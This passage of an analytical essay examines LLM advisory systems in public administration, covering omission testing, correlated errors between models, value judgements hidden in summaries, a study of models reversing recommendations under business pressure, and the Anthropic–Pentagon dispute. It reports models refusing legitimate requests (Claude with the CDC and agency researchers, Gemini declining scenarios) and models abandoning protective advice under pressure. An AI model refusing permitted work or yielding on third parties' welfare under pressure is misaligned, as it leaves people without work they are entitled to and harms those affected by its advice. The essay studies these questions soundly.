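A search system is easier to test than a summariser, since a question about food inspections usually has a right answer that staff can write down beforehand. A meeting summary that is good for someone who has to carry out the decisions may be bad for someone who needs to know who objected. This suggests that a system that fails its tests should cause concern, but passing them doesn't show that it will work on the next document.

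The third premise is the weakest, because it isn't true of every use. Asylum caseworkers read one kind of interview for one main purpose, so testing summaries of several hundred old transcripts would give a good idea of how reliable summaries of new ones would be. ETHOS itself accepts that enough testing could make summaries of highly procedural court proceedings trustworthy. But even a good test gives only an average error rate. If 5 per cent of summaries omit a decisive fact, the caseworker still doesn't know whether the shopkeeper's is one of them.

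ETHOS proposes tools that show officials what a summary left out, because telling them to check each summary doesn't help if checking takes an hour. Software could split the shopkeeper's transcript into passages, remove those that the summary covers and group the rest by subject. The official might see 12 passages about the shopkeeper's journey, eight about his shop and two about the police. Reading the last two would take less than a minute. The official could also ask for every omitted passage that mentions the police.

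This is one of the few remedies aimed directly at omissions, and it needs a trial. Its main weakness is that the software may mislabel what it left out, for example by putting the phone call in a group called "contact details". A keyword search, such as one for "police", avoids that problem but finds only the words the official thinks to type. Caseworkers with high targets may also skip this screen.

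### Advisers who argue against each other

An adviser who wants to find omissions can also help an official find them. *Advocates* (1999), by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, explains why an institution might prefer two partisans to one neutral investigator. Suppose an investigator looks for reasons to renew the ambulance contract and reasons to cancel it. If she finds only one kind, the ministry acts on it. If she finds both or neither, the ministry extends the contract for six months while it decides.

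The ministry can't see how hard its adviser works, so it pays her a bonus when her findings lead to a clear decision. Once she has found a good reason to renew, looking for a reason to cancel could only lose her the bonus. The ministry can solve this by hiring two people, one to look for reasons to renew and one to look for reasons to cancel, and paying each only if their own side wins. If both search and each search succeeds half the time, each wins a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), by finding a reason when the other doesn't. Someone who doesn't search never wins, so both will search if the bonus is worth more than four times the effort.

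This argument for advocates doesn't apply directly to LLMs, which don't need a bonus to search both sides. But assigning opposite sides to two systems can still expose selective advice. The Home Office could have one system list everything in the transcript that supports the shopkeeper's claim and another list everything that counts against it. The first would be instructed specifically to look for evidence like the phone call, which a neutral summary may leave out for lack of space. The official would read two short lists and look up the passages on which they conflict.

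The official would also have to avoid favouring a list because it is better written. A system told to find weaknesses will find some even in an honest account, such as the shopkeeper's uncertainty about the month. Two advocates help only if one finds what the other misses, which is less likely if both run on the same model.

### Models that fail together

Suppose that a summary omits a decisive fact in 100 cases out of 1,000. If a second system also omits it 10 per cent of the time and its errors are unrelated to the first's, both will omit it in only 10 cases. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the share of cases in which both fail is

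0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

The table applies this formula to correlations that researchers have measured in other tasks.

| Source of the second summary | Error correlation | Cases per 1,000 in which both omit the fact |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser with unrelated errors | 0 | 10 |
| A leading commercial model paired with an open-weight one | 0.07 | 16 |
| A leading model from another company | 0.42 | 48 |
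| The same small model, run again | 0.91 | 92 |

The two middle correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), in which LLMs judged which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies shared almost as many errors as Google's Gemini models did with each other (0.42 against 0.40). Open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared far fewer errors with the leading ones. The last correlation comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which small models estimated quantities. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise found that repeated runs of one model behave almost identically.

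On these figures, a second summary from another company would roughly halve the omissions, which may well justify five minutes of reading. But an official who sees two summaries agree may assume that the risk has fallen by nine-tenths.

Models share errors across many kinds of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 LLMs to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers tempt people as well as models.

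Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that 38 models shared failures on ten benchmarks even after accounting for tempting answers. They used a method based on file compression to measure how similar the models' ordinary writing was. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared failure and the least similar 0.086, where 0 means no more than chance would produce. An institution might gain by choosing models that write differently, although Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether teams of models chosen this way make better decisions.

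More advisers don't solve the problem. If every pair among k advisers has the same error correlation, together they provide about as much independent evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

advisers with unrelated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLMs had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, where unrelated errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

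A majority vote can do worse than the best model alone. On questions about Colombian law, 15 models voting together were right 84.3 per cent of the time, against 90.5 per cent for the best one, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly. An institution therefore does better to check the record when models disagree than to count votes. If 14 summaries omit the shopkeeper's phone call and one includes it, the official should check the record for the call.

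Forecasts may share errors too, though the evidence is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who independently and correctly give an event a 0.5 chance both have an error of −0.5 if it happens. Part of the correlation therefore reflects unpredictable outcomes rather than shared bias.

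Correlations between models vary enough from test to test that an institution can't rely on a figure from someone else's. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories answered questions from buried evidence, a task similar to finding one line in a long file. Their average error correlation was 0.43 under one scoring method and 0.21 under another, on only 41 questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model over 62 questions, while a group of other models averaged 0.90.

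Buying from several companies does not guarantee independent advice. The CIA wants to use more vendors so that no single company can constrain its work, according to Defense One. This may protect its supply of AI, but the models may still make the same mistakes. An institution can test two models by running both on 200 old files in which staff have already marked the decisive fact. If each model omits the fact in 20 files, both would be expected to omit it in about two of the same files if their errors were unrelated, and in nearly ten if their errors had a correlation of 0.42.

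## Whose values an advisory system carries

Two advisory systems can use the same facts from the ambulance file and still recommend different plans, because a recommendation also depends on judgments about what matters most. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon separated the factual premises of a decision from its value premises. A factual premise is a claim that evidence can in principle confirm or refute, such as "one ambulance in five arrives late". A value premise is an assumption about what should count or be preferred, such as "a late ambulance in a village matters as much as one in the city". Evidence can't prove a value premise, so Simon held that a decision can be correct only relative to the values it serves.

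Herbert Simon argued that elected politicians should settle the value premises of government decisions, because voters can remove them, while officials apply their expertise to the facts. He knew that real institutions never divide the work so neatly. But he didn't have in mind the company that trains an LLM, which also influences what the model treats as important. Neither voters nor ministers chose that company's priorities.

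### Can facts and values be separated?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that even a scientist who only reports facts has to make value judgements. For example, an inspector might be 90 per cent sure that an ambulance's brakes are unsafe. If the inspector writes "the brakes are unsafe", they are treating 90 per cent as sure enough. Whether it is sure enough depends on how bad a crash would be compared with taking a safe ambulance off the road. Every summary that changes "probably" to "is" contains the same kind of judgement without stating it.

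The philosopher Hilary Putnam developed another objection, that many words describe and judge at once. Calling a patient "vulnerable" or a company "reckless" reports something about them and suggests how to treat them. An official could replace such words with neutral ones, but would lose some of the information.

These objections refute the idea that an expert, or a piece of software, can supply pure facts and leave all the values to a minister. The distinction between facts and values is still useful, because people can ask whether a disagreement would remain if both sides accepted the same evidence. Suppose two officials disagree about whether to close a rural ambulance station. Better data could settle the matter if they disagree only about how many lives it saves, but not if they already agree that it saves one life a year at a cost of £2 million.

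### Relevance, order and outcomes

The definition of relevance used in a search or filter contains value judgments. A filter that scores letters by how many people a problem affects will rank a complaint about parking charges above one about a single patient's oxygen supply. A filter that scores them by the worst possible harm will do the reverse. Either filter could have excellent recall and precision by its own definition of relevance, so good results on those measures can't show that the definition is right.

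The choice of which outcomes to forecast reflects values. A system asked about a new housing scheme might forecast rents, tax revenue and traffic, because official statistics cover all three. It probably won't forecast whether elderly neighbours will become lonelier, because that forecast would be hard to score. Even a perfect forecast of the average waiting time for an ambulance draws attention away from the few patients who wait longest.

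Summaries carry values through what they include and what they put first. In a hypothetical planning dispute, a company wants to build a six-storey block of 90 flats on a disused bus depot. The council receives 400 responses, each making one main point.

| Main point | Responses |
|---|---|
| The scheme would remove parking spaces | 260 |
| The town needs more homes | 92 |
| Traffic would increase outside the school | 45 |
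| The block would darken the rooms of care home residents who can't go outdoors | 3 |

The planning officer has time to read three sentences. If the system ranks points by how many people made them, the officer reads:

> Most respondents (260 of 400) object to losing parking spaces. Ninety-two support the scheme because the town needs homes. Forty-five fear more traffic outside the school.

If the system ranks points by how badly the scheme could affect any one person, the officer reads:

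> Care home residents who cannot go outdoors fear losing their daylight. Parents fear that traffic outside the school could injure a child. Families in overcrowded housing say they need the flats.

Every sentence in both summaries accurately reflects the responses. After reading the summary ranked by numbers, the officer might ask the company to replace some flats with parking. After reading the one ranked by severity, the officer might ask it to lower the side of the block next to the care home. Both criteria are defensible, because ranking by numbers gives every resident equal weight and ranking by severity protects people whose group is too small to rank highly by numbers.

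Checking the summaries against the record can't settle which is better. Each leaves out one of the four points, and how serious that omission is depends on whether parking or daylight matters more. The tests for omissions described in earlier sections also depend on value judgements. Staff who mark the decisive fact in 200 old files apply their own value premises, so a system that passes the test has matched those premises as well as the facts.

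Law can partly settle which considerations count. English planning officers, for example, normally give no weight to a fall in the value of neighbouring houses. The council could settle more by writing its criterion into the prompt and publishing it. If nobody does so, the system's training will determine how it ranks the considerations.

### The behavioural feasible set

How far can an institution change the priorities that a model has acquired in training? Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tries to measure this. Taejin Park works at the Bank for International Settlements, although the paper gives his own views. He distinguishes three levels of control:

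1. The vendor trains the model towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment.
2. The organisation that buys the model writes the prompts and designs the workflow.
3. The user asks questions and judges the answers.

An organisation can make changes at its own level and guide its users, but it can't undo the vendor's training. Park calls the range of recommendations it can still get from the model the behavioural feasible set. He compares the training to a leash, because a prompt can move the model only a limited distance from its baseline. The baseline is how often the model recommends each option when nobody steers it towards one.

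He measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. To reverse a recommendation, a prompt must bring the probability of the favoured option from its baseline p to below one half. The distance to that point is

threshold = ½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

For p = 0.9, 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, and half the natural logarithm of 1/0.36 is 0.51 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, whereas a bit is based on logarithms to base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

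A nat is easier to picture as evidence. Suppose a prompt makes a model pick each of two options half the time, and an observer uses its answers to judge whether its behaviour has changed. If the model picked one option with probability 0.9 before the prompt, each answer multiplies the odds that it has changed by about 1.7 on average (e^0.51). If that probability was 0.99, each answer multiplies the odds by about 5 on average.

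| Baseline probability of the favoured option | Threshold in nats | Average change in the odds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.51 | × 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.61 | × 5.0 |
| 0.999 | 2.76 | × 15.8 |

A model that recommends one option 99 times out of 100 may look much like one that recommends it 90 times, but it needs about three times as large a shift to reverse its recommendation. An organisation can't use the formula to work out whether that shift is possible, because nobody outside the vendor knows how far the model can be shifted. Park therefore tested whether models would reverse their recommendations.

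### Twenty business decisions

He wrote 20 business scenarios, each with a protective option that fits the values vendors say they train for and another that serves the company's interests. In one, a food factory finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must either keep producing and monitor it or stop production and find the source. Each model answered every scenario 50 times with a single letter. It then answered again with one of three kinds of pressure added: shareholders demanding profit, a company close to bankruptcy, or competitors who had already chosen the other option.

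The models were OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, one from before and one from after the training that teaches it to follow instructions and behave as intended. Comparing the two Llama versions shows what that training changes. A reversal means a model favoured the protective option at baseline but chose it less than half the time under pressure.

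| | Llama before | Llama after | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios where it favoured the protective option at baseline | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Reversals under pressure | 20 of 30 | 5 of 57 | 15 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

Both commercial models kept their positions on physical safety and honesty under every kind of pressure. They differed most on the welfare of third parties such as suppliers' workers, where GPT reversed its position in seven of nine cases and Claude in one. In Claude's only reversal, it was told that the company might go bankrupt and advised all 50 times against giving long-term contractors employee benefits.

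Park concludes that the choice of vendor partly determines which trade-offs an organisation can make, and that better prompts can't solve the problem. The results support his point about vendors, since two companies' models responded very differently to identical prompts. They don't support his claim about prompts, because he deliberately kept the prompts simple, with each kind of pressure only a sentence or two long. None gave a reason to think the food was safer than it looked, and none stated a policy for the model to apply, as a council might by writing "rank objections by how many people made them".

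One of the three prompts often failed to apply pressure. When the trained Llama model was told that competitors had chosen the profitable option, it chose the protective option more often than before in nine of the 20 scenarios. It may have misinterpreted the prompt or treated competitors' choices as a poor argument, and neither would show that it had reached the limit of how far prompts can move it.

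The trained version of Llama reversed its choices under pressure less often than the untrained version, mainly because it started further from the halfway point. Before training, Llama chose the protective option 49 per cent of the time on average, as a model that picked letters at random would. Even in the ten scenarios where it favoured that option, it chose it only 58 per cent of the time, so a small shift was enough to count as a reversal. Pressure lowered that average by 15 percentage points, to 43 per cent, and lowered the trained version's by 10, from 92 to 82 per cent. The trained version therefore responded to pressure nearly as much as the untrained one.

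The threshold is a poor guide for comparing vendors. GPT and Claude both chose the protective option in every baseline answer, so the formula gives them the same threshold, yet GPT reversed its choice 15 times as often. In five scenarios, one of the three kinds of pressure made GPT stop choosing the protective option entirely. An organisation can't tell from a model's consistent baseline answers how often it will reverse them under pressure, so it has to test the model with realistic instructions.

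### When an unyielding model is useful

An organisation may also want its system to be rigid. A manager at the ambulance company might tell an advisory system that investors want lower costs. A system flexible enough to then recommend skipping brake inspections would be more dangerous than a rigid one. In another of Park's scenarios, elderly customers often buy add-ons they don't need, and the company can either encourage this or ask them to confirm the purchase. GPT recommended asking for confirmation every time, whatever the pressure, and few regulators would consider that a defect.

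In the harder cases, two legitimate aims conflict. Park gives the example of a body that must by law allocate scarce medical resources on clinical grounds, but whose model won't endorse the result because it looks like discrimination. He didn't test such a case, but something similar has happened in government. In 2025 a standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which works on dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, so at least one large customer could get a vendor to loosen its limits.

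Park left Google's Gemini out of his main analysis because it refused to answer many of the scenarios. A refusal stops the work, but an official can notice it more easily than a recommendation that favours the vendor's priorities, which looks like any other recommendation.

### Shareholders or customers first

In a second study, Park asked both versions of Llama to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Each version produced 400 rankings. After the later training, the share of rankings that put shareholders first fell from 69 to 28 per cent, and the share that put customers first rose from 8 to 42 per cent.

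This is good evidence that a vendor's training can change whose interests come first, at least in one small model. It also shows that removing the training wouldn't produce a neutral adviser, because the version without it already had strong priorities, presumably from the text it had learned from.

Park goes further, saying that training made the model differently biased instead of balanced. He gave five points to the group ranked first, four to the next and so on, averaged the results and measured how far they were from equal shares. The distance barely changed, from 0.316 to 0.300. But a ranking doesn't allow ties, so a model that gives almost equal weight to all five groups but always ranks them in the same order scores 0.4, the highest possible. A model can score zero only by varying the order until each group's average rank is the same, so the measure partly rewards inconsistency.

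The study also didn't test whether a prompt could change the ranking. Park's formula suggests that the required shift may be small. Reducing the distance from 0.3 to 0.1 needs a shift of at least ½ × (0.3 − 0.1)², or 0.02 nats, compared with 0.51 to reverse a recommendation with a baseline of 0.9. This is only a minimum, but it gives no reason to think that an organisation can't change the order it finds, and the greater danger is that it never checks what the order is.

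### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The question of who should set a model's limits went to court in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

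In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company in February 2026 that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which let him exclude it from defence contracts.

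The government's case begins with accountability, because voters and Congress can hold officials responsible for how the armed forces use their tools but have no such power over a company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. On this view, a company may turn down government business, but if it accepts, it can't expect to keep a say in operations. The Decoder reports that the CIA's deputy director similarly said his agency wouldn't let private companies dictate how it uses their technology.

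Anthropic argued first from its knowledge of the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law doesn't address what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain millions of separate records that nobody has time to read, and software could then combine them into a history of each person's movements. If the law hasn't caught up, requiring surveillance to be lawful is a weak limit. Amodei also accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another vendor.

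A restriction written into the contract is visible in advance, so a department that dislikes it can buy elsewhere. If the restriction is instead in the model's behaviour, the model may unexpectedly refuse a request in the middle of an operation, and people may die as a result. The government's argument is therefore strongest against unpredictable behaviour, and Anthropic's is strongest in defence of clauses that both sides have read. But a clause can also cause uncertainty if the two sides later disagree about what it covers and the department has come to depend on the product.

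Two courts have ruled differently on the government's measures against Anthropic. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the department could choose its vendors, but that its measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court found that the government issued the order because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

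The California court applied a law about the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law applied in Washington covers manipulation by "any person". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority of the appeals judges therefore did not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge would have. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they also thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.

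Under that reasoning, a vendor's training can itself be a security risk, and every vendor trains its models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the ruling could apply to other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. Those companies now have a reason not to insist on their restrictions, including those that reflect a real weakness in the product.

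But restrictions of this kind haven't disappeared. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its defence contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no direction of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether these limits are weaker than Anthropic's or only worded in a way the department could accept.

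Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. In late November the petition was still pending, and the Department of War could exclude Anthropic from its contracts.

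The surveillance clause matters more for advisory systems than the weapons clause, because mass surveillance is largely a filtering task. Software examines millions of people and picks out a few for an analyst to review, and a human then decides what happens to each of them.

### Rules on ideological neutrality

The American government also objects to values that vendors build in without saying so. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the LLMs that federal agencies buy. Its two principles are that models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and that they should be ideologically neutral. Under the second, developers shouldn't deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show that they comply by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions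 and test results. Agencies can make exceptions for national security systems.

A good argument for such a rule is that if a model slanted its summaries of planning objections towards one party's housing policy, taxpayers would be paying for advocacy they couldn't see. Disclosure would let officials correct for the slant.

But neutrality between parties doesn't settle most questions of value. Both summaries of the bus depot dispute are neutral in that sense, yet they support different decisions. The order also has to define what counts as ideology, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. A vendor that removes every consideration of equity from a model's advice is making a value judgement, just as it would be if it added such considerations. In the depot case, dropping equity might mean that the summary never mentions the care home residents. The disclosure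 requirement is therefore more useful than the neutrality requirement, because an agency can check whether a vendor has published its instructions.

### Dependence on foreign models

Other governments have less influence over vendors. British officials rely on models from the United States and China, which Dunn calls a matter of sovereignty. He reports that text written by an LLM has already entered an act of parliament. When he asked interviewees whether it was paranoid to fear that Britain was handing power to foreign models, even the most optimistic supporters of AI agreed the worry was reasonable.

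The fear is that a foreign government could cut off access, that a vendor could change a model without British officials noticing, or that the model's ordinary priorities might differ from those of British voters. In the Pentagon dispute, a government tried to force a vendor to change its terms, which makes outside pressure easier to imagine. If an American company alters a model to satisfy federal buyers and sells the same version abroad, a British council may end up using the altered model too.

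This remains a risk without a documented example. Dunn's interviewees describe what could happen, but he gives no evidence of a British decision that came out differently because of an American model's values. A model trained by a British company could also have priorities that ministers never chose. Dependence is still a reason for caution, because it limits what a government can do once it finds a problem. The more of its work a government builds around one model, the harder that model is to replace. Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, said that Britain should adopt AI faster than any other major economy.

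### What an institution can do

An open-weight model gives an institution the most control. The institution can run the model on its own computers, so no vendor can withdraw or change it, and can retrain it to follow the institution's priorities. But this takes skilled staff and careful testing, and the model starts with the values its vendor trained into it. A council that uses the model without retraining it keeps those values.

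Using several vendors helps when their models disagree, because disagreement shows the official that there is a choice to make, but this may not happen often. At baseline, GPT and Claude chose the protective option in all 2,000 of their answers to Park's scenarios. An official who consulted both might have mistaken a value the models shared for an established fact. Having a second vendor ready also makes it easier to leave the first. The Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within about seven months of the president's order (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), but few town councils could do the same.

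Some vendors publish the values they train for, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Park drew his six areas of conflict from what vendors had published, although he says their priorities are not disclosed. In every case, the commercial models leaned the way those sources suggested. Such documents are therefore a fair guide to which way a model will lean, but the gap between GPT and Claude shows that they are a poor guide to how firmly it will hold to a value or what it will do when two values conflict.

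Contract terms can fill some of these gaps. A ministry could require notice before the vendor changes a model, access to the old version while staff test the new one, and a deadline for fixing refusals that block legitimate work. A vendor is more likely to grant these terms to a defence department than to a district council, so smaller bodies may need to buy together.

All four options work better if the institution first tests its current system. The council could run the 400 depot responses through the model twice, with an instruction to rank points by numbers the first time and by severity the second. If the order changes as it should, the council controls that value premise and can decide it openly. If the model puts the care home first both times, the instruction isn't controlling the ranking, and the council can change the prompt, change the model or have a person write that part of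 the summary. It should also run the responses with no ranking instruction, to see which criterion the model has been using by default.

### Human advisers have values too

A planning officer who grew up in overcrowded housing may put the need for homes first in every brief, and no published specification describes her priorities. The executives in Simon's experiment saw different problems in the same case, depending on their department. An LLM has an advantage over such advisers because an institution can measure what the LLM favours with a swap test like the one on gender in care records.

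No adviser is free of values, but one model's values can affect advice at many institutions. Suppose 300 councils each receive a borderline housing scheme, and each planning officer is as likely to favour approval as refusal. If the officers judge independently, about 150 councils will get advice to approve, and the number will almost always fall between 130 and 170. If all 300 rely on one model that leans towards approval, they may all get that advice, with the same consideration at the top of every summary.

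One argument for uniform advice is that applicants in neighbouring towns can reasonably expect similar treatment. The alternative is to let each town weigh parking against daylight in its own way. Choosing between the two is a value judgement, which in Britain Parliament and elected councils have the authority to make. If nobody checks how the model ranks parking and daylight, the choice will depend on the model's training rather than on their decision.
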